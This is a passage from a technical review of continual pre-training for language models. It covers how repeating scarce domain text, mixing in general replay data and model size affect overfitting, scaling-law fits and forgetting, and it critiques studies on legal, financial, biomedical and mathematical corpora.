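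Overfitting to the repeated pages is an obvious way domain-only training could get worse. Larger models memorise more easily, and they had less unique legal text per parameter, with 5.6 tokens for the smallest model and 0.6 for the largest.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found the same pattern in models trained from scratch on repeated general text. With a fixed set of unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. Between those two sizes, the best number of passes shrank roughly as N^(−0.48), where N is the number of parameters, compared with N^(−0.44) between the smallest and largest legal models. Lovelace and colleagues also found that repetition harms larger models more.

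The close match between the exponents is partly luck, since each comes from only two points. It still shows that the falling number of passes needs no explanation specific to domain training. If general text behaves the same way, larger models should have a higher efficiency ratio whenever the specialised corpus is fixed and the general corpus lasts for the whole run.

The absolute numbers don't match as well. For the same amount of unique text per parameter, a power law through the two from-scratch results puts the best stopping point at about 13 passes for the smallest legal model and 4 for the largest. The observed minima came after about a third as many passes. General training could explain this, because a model that has already had it gains less from each further pass. The exam score may also respond to overconfidence earlier than a loss on held-out text does.

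Forgetting is another possible explanation. A bar exam also tests reading, reasoning and answering multiple-choice questions, which the base model learned earlier. Training only on legal web pages could weaken these skills before the model began to overfit the pages. Malaquias Junior and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every model size. If that rate was too high for the largest model, it would have sped up both learning and forgetting.

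More unique legal text would help to separate these explanations. Chai and Xiong found that when unique data grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes barely changed. If overfitting produced the rising ratio, giving each model the same number of unique legal tokens per parameter should remove most of the rise. But the 14-billion-parameter model would need about 78 billion unique legal tokens, more than the entire Portuguese corpus. An easier test would be to track the loss on held-out legal pages as well as the exam score. Overfitting would worsen both, whereas a loss of general skills could worsen the exam score while the legal loss kept falling.

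Malaquias Junior and colleagues expect all their trends to persist if the legal and general corpora grow in proportion. They base this on the D-CPT Law, but the experiments behind that law involved little repetition. With a larger corpus and the same compute budget, the specialised models would repeat less text. If the overfitting explanation is right, their minima should then come later and the ratio should fall.

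### Model size and compute

They also report that the best model size grows more steeply with compute in specialised training than in general training, and advise using larger models for specialisation. The published minima show where this comes from. The next table gives the compute each model had used at its lowest perplexity on the legal exam:

| Parameters | Specialised | General |
|---|---|---|
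| 1.5 billion | 3.0 × 10^20 | 4.9 × 10^20 |
| 14 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

Every general run stopped improving at nearly the same number of tokens, so the compute used to reach that point grew in proportion to model size, about 9.3-fold. This gives N ∝ C^1.0, where N is model size and C is compute. In the specialised runs, the same increase in model size raised this compute only 3.5-fold, which gives N ∝ C^1.8. Scaling laws for models trained from scratch have an exponent of about 0.5.

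Each model size has a single point, at the compute where that model scored best. Finding a compute-optimal allocation would require comparing several sizes at the same compute, so neither exponent describes one. The exponent of 1.0 for general training follows from giving every model the same length of run. The steeper line for specialised training reflects the same finding that larger models reach their minimum after fewer tokens, so it isn't further evidence.

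An exponent above one would also be a strange allocation rule, because it implies that a developer with more compute should train on less text, with D2 shrinking as C^(−0.8). That might make sense when extra passes over the same text do harm, but then the limit comes from the supply of legal text and would change if the developer found more.

The runs could still be used to answer the allocation question. With 3.0 × 10^20 operations, a developer could train the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 33.6 billion tokens or the 14-billion-parameter model for 3.6 billion. Comparing the two models at those checkpoints would show which is better. The earlier comparisons at fixed compute suggest that the larger model, which started from a lower loss, would be better. That result would be a more convincing reason for the advice to use larger models.

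### General exams in Portuguese and English

Filtering for legal pages might help simply by selecting better text, since legal writing is usually edited and grammatical, and removing spam would help with any exam. To check this, Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested the models on 1,527 questions from recent Portuguese exams in other subjects, using the checkpoints that had done best in the specialised domain. The general models scored higher. If the filter had only improved the quality of the text, the specialised models should have scored higher on these exams too.

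The test rules out quality as the only cause, but quality could still contribute. Training repeatedly on a narrow set of pages could harm performance in other subjects more than the better writing improves it, which would produce the same net result. Separating the two effects would require a control dataset of well-written pages on subjects other than law, also 8.4 billion tokens long and repeated seven times.

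On MMLU, which is in English, the advantage reversed. The researchers used its 4,688 high-school and college questions to measure what the base models already knew. As model size increased, the specialised models had lower perplexity than the general ones, which they describe as diminishing forgetting.

They attribute this to the shorter training of the larger specialised models, and the token counts support that explanation. At 14 billion parameters, the specialised model had trained on 12.6 billion tokens of Portuguese and the general model on about 54 billion, so the general model had over four times as long to forget its English. Specialised text may cause as much forgetting per token as general text, or more, and only a comparison after equal numbers of tokens would show whether it does. However, Gu and colleagues found that larger models could take a higher share of finance text at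 equal training lengths of up to 20 billion tokens, which gives some independent support for an effect of size.

Whatever the cause, a developer benefits when a specialised model reaches its best legal score early, but only by stopping training at that point. The model will then have lost less of its English than a general model trained to its own best legal score.

### Filtering with fewer repeats

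An experiment with less repetition gives a cleaner view of how the benefit of filtering depends on size. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Curió-Edu 7B*, also adapted models to Portuguese, and two of them had worked on the legal experiment. They kept web pages that a classifier rated as educational or scientific, which left about 10 billion tokens, and trained on these for two passes. The comparison models read 20 billion tokens of unfiltered text from the same corpus. The scores are normalised averages over more than 40 Portuguese tasks:

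| Model | Before training | Unfiltered, 20 billion tokens | Filtered, 20 billion tokens | Unfiltered, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 29.2 | 32.9 | 37.6 | 34.6 |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 10.1 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

At equal compute, filtering raised the larger model's score by 4.7 points and the smaller one's by 0.7. The larger model did better with filtered text even when the unfiltered run was five times as long, while the smaller model did slightly worse. (Elsewhere the paper gives the filtered 7-billion-parameter model a final score of 36.3, which would reduce its gain at equal compute to 3.4 points.)

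These scores come from fixed amounts of training, so the larger model's bigger gain doesn't depend on when each model reached its minimum. Repetition is also a less likely explanation, because there were only two passes. The result therefore supports the idea that larger models make better use of selected text, which the efficiency ratio could not establish.

This is weaker evidence about specialisation. The filter selected for educational value, not for a profession, and the larger model improved in every category of task, including common sense and social media. That looks more like a gain from better text than from a narrower subject. The two models also came from different families, Llama 2 and TinyLlama, with different earlier training. The small model scored below zero on exam questions with either kind of text, which is worse than guessing on this normalised scale, so its exam scores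 couldn't show much benefit from better training data.

### A small study of company filings

The experiments so far in this comparison used billions of tokens. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, by Jesse Ponnock, tests the effect of training on only a few hundred million tokens of financial text. Ponnock collected ten years of filings that 1,000 companies made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. He kept the long passages of prose, removed near-duplicates and stopped at 400 million tokens. He then trained the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 for one pass over this text, recording the loss roughly every 25 million tokens.

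The loss on held-out filings fell smoothly for both models and was lower throughout for the larger one. Ponnock fitted a power law to each curve and describes the exponents as shallow, meaning their absolute values are far below one. That description is not very informative, because it also fits every token exponent found for models trained from scratch, including Chinchilla's 0.37. He held the learning rate constant, so learning-rate decay can't explain the slope, but other problems remain.

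His power law has no irreducible loss, or floor, and leaving it out can greatly change the exponent when the curve is nearly flat. Suppose the loss is 1.80 after 50 million tokens and 2 percent lower, 1.764, after 400 million. A power law without a floor gives an exponent of 0.01. If the true floor is 1.70, the same two losses give an exponent of 0.21. Extended to 8 billion tokens, the first curve predicts a loss of 1.713 and the second 1.734, so the improvement predicted from the extra text is 1.7 times as large without the floor.

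When the loss changes by only a few percent, many smooth curves look straight on logarithmic axes, so a straight line doesn't show which curve is right. Gu and colleagues could not determine the exponent for finance text even with 20 billion tokens, fifty times as many as Ponnock used.

Ponnock also concludes that returns diminish after about 200 to 300 million tokens. His power law has no such turning point, because every doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same percentage. Going from 50 to 200 million tokens is two doublings and going from 200 to 400 million is one, so most of the improvement would come before 200 million even without a turning point. If the flattening is real, it is evidence against a power law without a loss floor.

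He takes the small exponents as a sign that company filings are regular and easy to learn. Regular text should have a low loss, but it need not have a small exponent. The exponents might instead be small because the base models had already seen many filings, or because their long general training had slowed further learning, as Liew and Kato's results would suggest.

General-text loss, measured on Wikipedia, varied by about 0.01 in both models, which Ponnock regards as noise. He infers that finance is a narrow domain shift that leaves general knowledge intact. An equally simple explanation is that the models changed very little, because the learning rate was 5 × 10^−6 and the corpus was small. Ibrahim and colleagues found that lower peak learning rates reduce both forgetting and adaptation, and Ponnock's modest improvement on the filings fits that pattern. His results show that general-text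 loss stayed stable under these settings, but not that it would with longer training or a higher learning rate.

### From 3 billion parameters to 70 billion

Ponnock estimates that, for a comparable relative improvement, a model with 32 billion parameters would need 4 to 8 billion tokens of financial text and one with 70 billion would need about 8 to 15 billion. He calls these projections coarse, but results from two model sizes can't support even a coarse projection to models this much larger.

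A straight line on logarithmic axes can pass exactly through any two points, so two model sizes can't show whether the relation with size is a power law. Any accidental difference between the two models, such as a different training recipe, also changes the slope. The larger model is about three times the size of the smaller one, and the projection extends to 70 billion parameters, 23 times the size of the larger model. If the slope is wrong by 0.3, the projected requirement for a model of that size would be off by a factor of about 2.6.

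The projected amounts don't seem to come from the measured curves. Multiplying 400 million tokens by the ratio of model sizes gives 4.3 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model and 9.3 billion for the 70-billion one, near the bottom of each range. This calculation follows the rule for training from scratch that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which the experiments with existing models give little reason to trust. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to improve slightly more than the smaller one on the same text, so the measurements give no reason to expect larger models to need more data and, if anything, suggest they need less.

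The study also has no control run on general text. Its falling loss shows that training on the filings helped, but some of the improvement could have come from any further training, for example because the models adjusted to passages of 1,024 tokens. Each run took less than ten hours on one H100 chip, so training both models on an equal amount of web text would have taken less than one more day.

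## Experiments that repeat scarce domain data

Many fields have only a few hundred million tokens of usable text, so a long training run has to repeat the same data. The Chinchilla law doesn't account for this repetition because it counts every token as new. With the refitted coefficients, its data term is 2.47 after one pass over 100 million tokens and 0.59 after fifty passes, the same as for 5 billion different tokens. In practice, a model learns less from later passes than from the first, and eventually the loss on unseen text starts to rise.

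Most experiments on repeating scarce domain data trained models from scratch, with the domain text in the mixture from the first step. There is much less evidence about repetition in continual pre-training.

### From diminishing returns to overfitting

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) extended the Chinchilla law to repeated data by replacing the token count with a smaller number of effective tokens:

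U_eff = U·(1 + m0·(1 − e^(−(m−1)/m0)))

U is the number of unique tokens, m is the number of passes, and m0 is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. If m0 were 15, four passes would count as 3.7U new tokens, twenty as 11.8U, and no number of passes as more than 16U. They found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text, which became a common rule of thumb. Chai and Xiong got a similar result with a fixed number of training tokens. Four passes over a quarter of the text raised the loss by less than 2 percent compared with a single pass over new text, but 16 passes raised it by 10 to 50 percent.

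In this formula, effective data can level off but never shrink, so the predicted loss never rises. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting. Their simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·m)^β + P·(m − 1)·N/U

The penalty grows with each pass, and it is larger for large models and small corpora. If compute is no constraint, setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best number of passes:

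m* = (βB·U^(1−β)/(P·N))^(1/(1+β))

If β is 0.37, as in Chinchilla, m* falls as N^(−0.73) for a fixed corpus. A developer with a lot of compute and little text should therefore train a larger model for fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. The optimum under the 2023 law was 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Under their most detailed law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 17.7. They traced the older law's bias toward small models to base coefficients taken from another group's runs.

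Weight decay ten times stronger than usual also reduced P by about 70 percent. In the formula, that reduction alone would raise the best number of passes 2.4-fold.

### Mixing scarce text with fresh text

Those experiments repeated the whole training corpus. A developer with little domain text would normally mix it with general text, which doesn't run out. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text included mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers, as well as German, French and Swahili. Corpus sizes ranged from 10 million to 2.5 billion tokens. If r is the domain share and D is the total number of training tokens, the number of passes is

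m = r·D/U

For each corpus, the researchers varied r to find the lowest loss on the scarce text. The best number of passes rose as training went on and reached 15 to 20, far above the old rule of four passes. They attribute this to the general text, which limits overfitting by continually giving the model new material. When they had enough German text to avoid any repetition, a higher German share always gave a lower German loss, so the general text had helped because German was scarce.

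Larger models began to overfit sooner, but they still reached a lower loss than smaller ones at every training budget.

Loosening the quality filter sometimes works better than making more passes over the same data. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of web pages by quality, 26 million tokens, with a larger set from the 90th to the 99th percentile. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the small set and 2.33 with the larger one. When they cut the sets to equal size, the stricter filter always did better. A team that selects domain pages with a classifier faces the same choice when it sets the cut-off.

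### The repetition-aware law

The Apple law applies the 2023 formula only to the scarce text:

D_eff = (1 − r)·D + τ·U_eff

L = E + A/N^β + B·N^δ/D_eff^α + γ·r

The first part of D_eff counts the general tokens, which are all new. The second counts the effective domain tokens, and τ is the number of general tokens that one domain token is worth. In the loss, A/N^β is the usual term for the extra loss of a small model. The factor N^δ makes a shortage of data raise the loss more for larger models, and γ·r is a penalty for a high domain share.

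To measure how useful the law is, the researchers calculated how many training tokens a developer would waste by following it. They took the loss at the recommended share and checked how much earlier training at the best share would have reached that loss. The second column below shows the median waste when they fitted a version without the size terms to the first half of training and tested it on the second half. For the other columns, they fitted the full law to smaller models and tested it on the largest. They counted a recommendation outside the range of tested shares as 100 percent waste.

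| Law | Same model size | Largest German model | Largest mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple law | 26% | 58% | 24% |
| Repeated tokens count as new | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| Exponent shrinks with each pass | 31% | 100% | 22% |
| Domain and general text pooled | 47% | 100% | 84% |

Ignoring repetition clearly makes a law's predictions much worse. The Apple law's lead over the law with a shrinking exponent is much smaller, and its forecasts for larger models are poor. A law can also predict most losses well and still give the wrong mixture. For the largest French model, the Apple law explained 93 percent of the variation in loss, but its recommended share was outside the tested range. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of shares they tried at that size.

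The formula itself has two weaknesses. At a fixed share, D_eff always grows with further training, so the predicted loss always falls, whereas the measured loss rose sharply after too many passes. The other problem is the effect of model size. For a fixed budget, raising the domain share increases D_eff only until one more domain token is worth no more than the general token it replaces:

τ·e^(−(m−1)/m0) = 1, or m = 1 + m0·ln τ

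If m0 were 10 and τ were 5, the ceiling would be 17 passes. The penalty γ·r puts the optimum below that. A larger model gives more weight to the data term, through N^δ, which moves the predicted optimum back towards the ceiling. The law therefore implies that larger models should make more passes within the same token budget, but the measured optimum moved the other way. This may partly explain why the forecast for the largest German model was so wasteful.

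### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and will train a model of 101 million parameters on 30 billion tokens in all. Sedova and colleagues ran an experiment with this model and budget, using the law they had fitted to German to choose the number of passes. It recommended 35 passes over Wikipedia. If the corpus was the middle-sized one in their study, which had 100 million tokens, the domain share is

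r = m·U/D = 35 × 0.1/30 = 11.7 percent

The same run included a second scarce corpus, 500 million tokens of scientific papers. Repeating it for 17 passes, the number calculated from the law, took up another 28.3 percent of the training tokens and left 60 percent for general text. This mixture gave a lower average loss on the two domains than the best mixture with shares proportional to corpus size. The result is encouraging because the researchers had not fitted the law to either domain.

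The number of passes does not need to be exact. In the runs with two scarce corpora, a wide range of pass counts did at least as well as the best mixture trained with 10 percent less compute, especially when the corpora were small.

### Why small trials recommend too much domain text

A developer without a fitted law might try several shares of domain data in short runs and use the best one for the full run. In the example, a trial one sixteenth as long, with the same share of 11.7 percent, would repeat the Wikipedia text 2.2 times instead of 35. So little repetition does almost no harm, so a much higher share looks better in the trial. In the music runs in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the best share also fell as runs got longer.

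In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how large this error can be. They trained models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters on web text mixed with about 120 million tokens of either Wikipedia articles or biomedical abstracts. For the largest model, the share of Wikipedia text that worked best in the shortest trial was 85 percentage points higher than the share that worked best in the full run. The best share must therefore have been at least 85 percent in the trial and at most 15 percent in the full run.

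They fix this by shrinking the domain corpus along with the run. In the example, the trial would use only 6.25 million of the 100 million Wikipedia tokens, so it would still make 35 passes over them. This reduced the error for the largest model from 85 to 10 points with Wikipedia and from 70 to 15 with the biomedical abstracts.

The remedy failed for the smallest model, where the error with Wikipedia rose from 25 to 55 points. It may have failed because shrinking the corpus also cut the unique domain text per parameter to a sixteenth. Under the law of Lovelace and colleagues, this reduction makes each extra pass more harmful, so the trial could underestimate how much domain text to use.

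Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler method, running uncontrolled trials at two lengths and extrapolating the best number of passes with a straight line. For the largest model, this gave errors of 9 and 13 points, about as good as one controlled trial. The two uncontrolled trials used 19 percent of the full run's tokens for each mixture tested, while the controlled trial used about 6 percent, so matching the number of passes mainly saves compute.

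### Do larger models tolerate fewer passes?

A trial on a smaller model can also mislead. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026), models of five sizes trained on 100 million tokens of biomedical papers or court decisions. The domain share was always 80 percent, so each extra pass lengthened the run by 125 million tokens. These were the best of the seven pass counts that they tried at every size:

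| Parameters | Biomedical papers | Court decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 | 48 |
| 50 million | 32 | 32 |
| 80 million | 16 | 24 |
| 200 million | 12 | 12 |
| 520 million | 8 | 12 |

The smallest model did best with the highest repetition count tested, so its optimum could be higher. As model size N grows from 50 to 520 million parameters, the best count falls roughly as N^(−0.59) for the papers and N^(−0.42) for the court decisions. Chai and Xiong's results imply an exponent between these two, −0.48, for general text.

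When the 520-million-parameter model used the number of passes that was best for the 80-million-parameter one, its loss was 0.85 higher on the papers and 2.49 higher on the court decisions than with its own best number. Wang and Kanamori therefore use small models only to pick three candidates, which they then test at full size. They pick them by extrapolating how far each count's loss will be above the minimum in larger models. The three candidates included the best of the seven counts at both 200 and 520 million parameters. But a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes did just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the selection method is needed.

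Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the opposite trend, with the best number of passes over the domain corpus rising slightly with model size. In their experiments, every model had the same number of training tokens per parameter, more than 100, and the domain corpus grew in proportion. The best number of passes was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text.

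The two results are compatible because the experiments held different things constant. Wang and Kanamori's largest model, at its best number of passes over the biomedical papers, trained on only a billion tokens, about two per parameter. The Apple runs fall between the two experiments, with a fixed domain corpus but about 100 training tokens per parameter. With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in training was 9.5 percent for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 percent for the 539-million-parameter one. These shares equal 19 and 20 passes over the German data, so the best number of passes hardly changed with model size.

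A larger model thus seems to need fewer passes over the data when the amount of training is fixed, but not when training grows with model size. The first case is more relevant to someone choosing among released models, who usually has one domain corpus and one budget. For them, a number of passes tuned on a small model will tend to be too high for a large one.

The low pass counts that Li and colleagues found also show that 15 to 20 passes is not a general limit. Their domain corpora made up 2.5 to 10 percent of all training tokens, so twenty passes would have filled at least half the run. In the Apple experiments with two scarce corpora, the best number of passes similarly fell below seven when the corpora were largest. Within the range that Li and colleagues tested, however, corpus size had almost no effect on the best number of passes.

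The learning-rate schedule also affects how many times data can be repeated. Li and colleagues found that models overfitted after fewer passes when the rate began to decay earlier, and could repeat the data most before overfitting when the rate stayed constant. The Apple runs used a constant rate, so their limits may be too high for a second stage with a long decay.

### Evidence from continual pre-training

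None of these laws has a term for earlier general training (D1), whose effect could plausibly go either way. A model that already knows the field has less to gain from another pass. But the second stage often uses a low learning rate, so each pass changes the model less.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*. They continued training existing models, mostly a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. They repeated 100 million tokens of mathematics and filled the rest of a 5-billion-token budget with general text. Accuracy on mathematics problems kept rising up to 30 passes through the mathematics data, the most they tried at that budget. In a longer run, accuracy peaked at about 50 passes and then fell sharply. In a separate test, the loss on held-out mathematics was lowest after 25 passes.

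These counts are well above the 8 to 12 passes that worked best for Wang and Kanamori's 520-million-parameter model, which also had 100 million domain tokens. This suggests that a small pre-trained model can tolerate more repetition than one trained from scratch, but the comparison is rough because the domains, domain shares and schedules differed. In the 5-billion-token test, the domain share also rose from 2 to 60 percent as the number of passes increased, so some of the improvement came from seeing more mathematics and less general text.

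Wang and colleagues also looked at which tokens caused the overfitting. Loss on the half of the tokens that were easiest for the base model to predict stayed close to zero throughout. Loss on the hardest quarter fell and then rose. To reduce the overfitting, they hid some of the easy tokens in the input, and hid more of them as training went on. With up to a tenth hidden, the lowest loss came after 50 passes instead of 25, although it improved only from 0.704 to 0.689.

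Larger models trained without replay seem to stop benefiting from repeated data much sooner. In the bar-exam experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model did best after one and a half passes over the legal pages. *PLLuM* (2025), a project on Polish language models, reports that repeating pre-training data could easily lead to overfitting. When the project fine-tuned a large mixture-of-experts model for five passes, validation loss was lowest after the first, while scores for overlap with reference texts peaked after two or three. This result comes from fine-tuning rather than continual pre-training, but it also shows that the best stopping point depends on the measure.

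Some evidence suggests that general text also protects against overfitting in a second stage. In Kotha and Liang's small-model experiments, replaying general text lowered the target loss below that of ordinary fine-tuning with the best number of passes. The total number of training steps stayed the same because the replayed text replaced some general pre-training. The gain was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. This agrees with the Apple result that general text can improve results in the domain itself when domain text is scarce.

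Other remedies for scarce data work less reliably when an existing model is trained further than when a model is trained from scratch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested several on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches and repeated passes helped, as they had in training from scratch, but stronger weight decay did not. An existing model may therefore not show the 70 percent reduction in overfitting that Lovelace and colleagues measured. Combining the predictions of several separately trained models helped most. The best combinations, trained on those 4 billion tokens, outperformed a single model trained on the full 73 billion, though they took more compute to run.

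## Measurements of forgetting

When domain text is plentiful, the main reason to add replay is to limit forgetting, so how much replay is worth adding depends on how much the model would forget without it. With a formula to predict that forgetting, a developer could choose between domain-only and mixed training without trying both.

### A law for the rise in general loss

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted such a formula to 1,500 runs. They pre-trained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on about 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then continued training each model on plain text from 12 domains. The domain corpora were tiny, at 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and general text supplied between 0 and 5 percent of the second stage. They recorded the general loss at the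 checkpoint with the lowest domain loss on unseen text:

L_after = L_before + A·D^β/((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

D is the number of unique domain tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of general text. A larger corpus takes longer to overfit, so the model trains for more steps and drifts further from its starting point. In the formula, replaying general text has the same effect as adding parameters, and B sets the size of that effect. For court opinions B is 263, so 1 percent of general text is equivalent to a 3.6-fold increase in parameters. For a set of mathematics exercises, where forgetting was severe, the same share is equivalent to a 92-fold increase.

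The constant E is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, and no amount of replay removes it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which they held fixed above its final pre-training value. This is the re-warming effect that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, and decaying the learning rate at the end of the second stage would probably undo some of it.

The published coefficients give these rises in general loss for 30 million domain tokens:

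| Domain | 41 million parameters, no replay | 41 million, 1% replay | 1.27 billion, no replay | 1.27 billion, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Program code | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The law's average error was 0.49 percent, compared with more than 0.82 percent for a version with separate additive terms. When the researchers held out the largest model and the largest corpora, the error was 0.73 percent of the total loss. At a loss of 3, that is 0.022, almost as large as the entire term that depends on size and data for the largest model on court opinions, which is 0.023. A developer can therefore use the law to predict that a billion-parameter model will forget little in a short run, but not precisely how little.

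The exponent on model size also reflects other differences between the models. The number of pre-training tokens grew in proportion to model size. The two largest models also had a lower peak learning rate, and because the second-stage rate was a fixed fraction of that peak, theirs was less than a third of that used for the smaller models. Lower learning rates reduce forgetting, so they may explain some of the apparent benefit of size.

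### How far one percent goes

Bethune and colleagues suggest 1 percent replay as a rule of thumb. In their runs, the share of general text hardly changed the best domain loss. When the domain data was 900,000 tokens of company emails, a little general text even lowered the domain loss, most clearly in small models. In one run, the model reached its best domain loss after training on only about 600,000 tokens of replay.

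The rule doesn't extend to continual pre-training on billions of tokens. Que and colleagues saw general loss keep rising when general text made up 5 percent of the mixture or less. Ibrahim and colleagues used 25 percent general text when the new data was in a different language. Thede and Chen trained Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron for about two and a half passes over 5 billion tokens of legal text. General loss rose by 0.553 without replay and by 0.125 with 10 percent replay. The forgetting law, with its coefficients for court opinions, predicts rises of 0.085 without replay and 0.062 with it.

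An error this large is not surprising, because the prediction extends the law to over 160 times as much domain text and a model nine times as large. Nemotron had also been pre-trained on roughly 1,700 tokens per parameter instead of 100, and its peak learning rate in the second stage was 12 times the one Bethune and colleagues used for their largest model. But the error means that the law extrapolates accurately only over modest distances, and that someone planning a long run should allow for more than 1 percent.

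### Does a larger model forget less?

Under the forgetting law, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the part of the rise in loss that depends on model size by a factor of 2 to 6.5, depending on the domain. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found an effect in the same direction in much smaller models, most of which had at most 46 million parameters. They pre-trained models of several sizes on English until all had the same loss, then trained each on Spanish until it reached a fixed target, and found that the larger models forgot less English.

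They attribute this to spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model that had trained on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, could improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English if training penalised changes to its predictions on earlier text. But the comparison at equal starting loss doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens and so were also less heavily trained.

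Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined released models. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math with the general models from which Alibaba had made them, on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. Average scores can hide forgetting when a model loses some facts and gains others, so they counted the questions that each model answered correctly before domain training and wrongly afterwards. They then subtracted the number expected from guessing,

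F_chance = (1 − a)·(1 − a′)/(k − 1)

where a and a′ are the accuracies before and after and k is the number of options. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, the correction is 2 percentage points.

Forgetting was low to moderate across subjects, higher in the mathematics models, and slightly lower in larger models. Some of the measured forgetting may be a failure to answer in the expected format. In a supplementary test, a coding model could answer a question about an American president and then continue with program code, which made its answer hard to extract. The answers were also sampled with some randomness, so a question that a model gets right half the time can change from right to wrong with no change in knowledge. The correction for guessing doesn't remove this noise.

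Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that larger models did not forget less during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer science questions, using many combinations of settings, and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on older benchmarks. The larger models started with better general scores, but all three sizes lost similar amounts of general ability for the same gain in accuracy on the new task.

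| Study | Models | Second stage | Measure of forgetting | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | Up to 30 million unique domain tokens | General loss at the best domain loss | Much less forgetting |
| Marek and colleagues | Mostly up to 46 million | Text, up to a fixed target loss | General loss | Less forgetting at equal starting loss |
| Harmon and colleagues | Released code and mathematics models | Developer's own domain training | Answers that changed from right to wrong | Slightly less forgetting |
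| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Answers to science questions | Benchmark accuracy for a given gain | No change |

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) measured the reverse of forgetting, so it does not belong in this table despite its title. Harwani and Zheng tested whether early training on one kind of data makes a model worse at learning a later kind, which they call primacy bias. The effect shrank as small image classifiers grew, but it persisted in language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Language models that began with code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher English loss than those that began with English.

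The language-model result may simply reflect how much English each model saw. The second half of training was the same for every model and three-quarters English, so the models that began with English saw 2.3 times as much English in total. Training was also short, at 1.4 to 2.9 bytes of text per parameter, so more English should lower the English loss regardless of the order. Harwani and Zheng attribute the gap to models being too small for their data, but report that training was largely long enough to converge. An experiment on the image classifiers comes closest to measuring forgetting. After the second phase, networks of every size had lost most of the random labels they had memorised in the first.

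### Why the measurements disagree

Thede and Chen's runs without replay show how much the choice of measure matters. They trained models of several sizes on German text and recorded both the rise in general loss and the drop in benchmark accuracy, averaged over four groups of abilities:

| Model | Rise in general loss | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.521 | 19.7 |
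| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Nemotron, 12 billion | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion | 0.437 | 5.0 |

In the same runs, forgetting falls with model size in both families when measured by accuracy, but rises from 9 to 35 billion parameters in one family and from 12 to 30 billion in the other when measured by loss. The largest model in each family is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it differs from the smaller models in more than size. Each result also comes from a single run.

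Comparisons of forgetting also depend on whether a study accounts for how much each model learned. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its German loss by 0.473 and the 9-billion one by 0.371, because the larger model was already better at German. Dividing the rise in general loss by this reduction gives 1.10 for the smaller model and 1.13 for the larger. The larger model forgot less in total, but almost the same amount relative to what it learned, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for science questions.

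Their other main result may explain why. Forgetting correlates with how much fine-tuning changes a model's predictions on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A curve based on this measure explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 percent in language models. If the same holds for continual pre-training, a larger model would forget less when it already predicts the domain well, because its predictions would change less. It would not have this advantage when the training answers come from another model with its own style, as they did in the science experiment.

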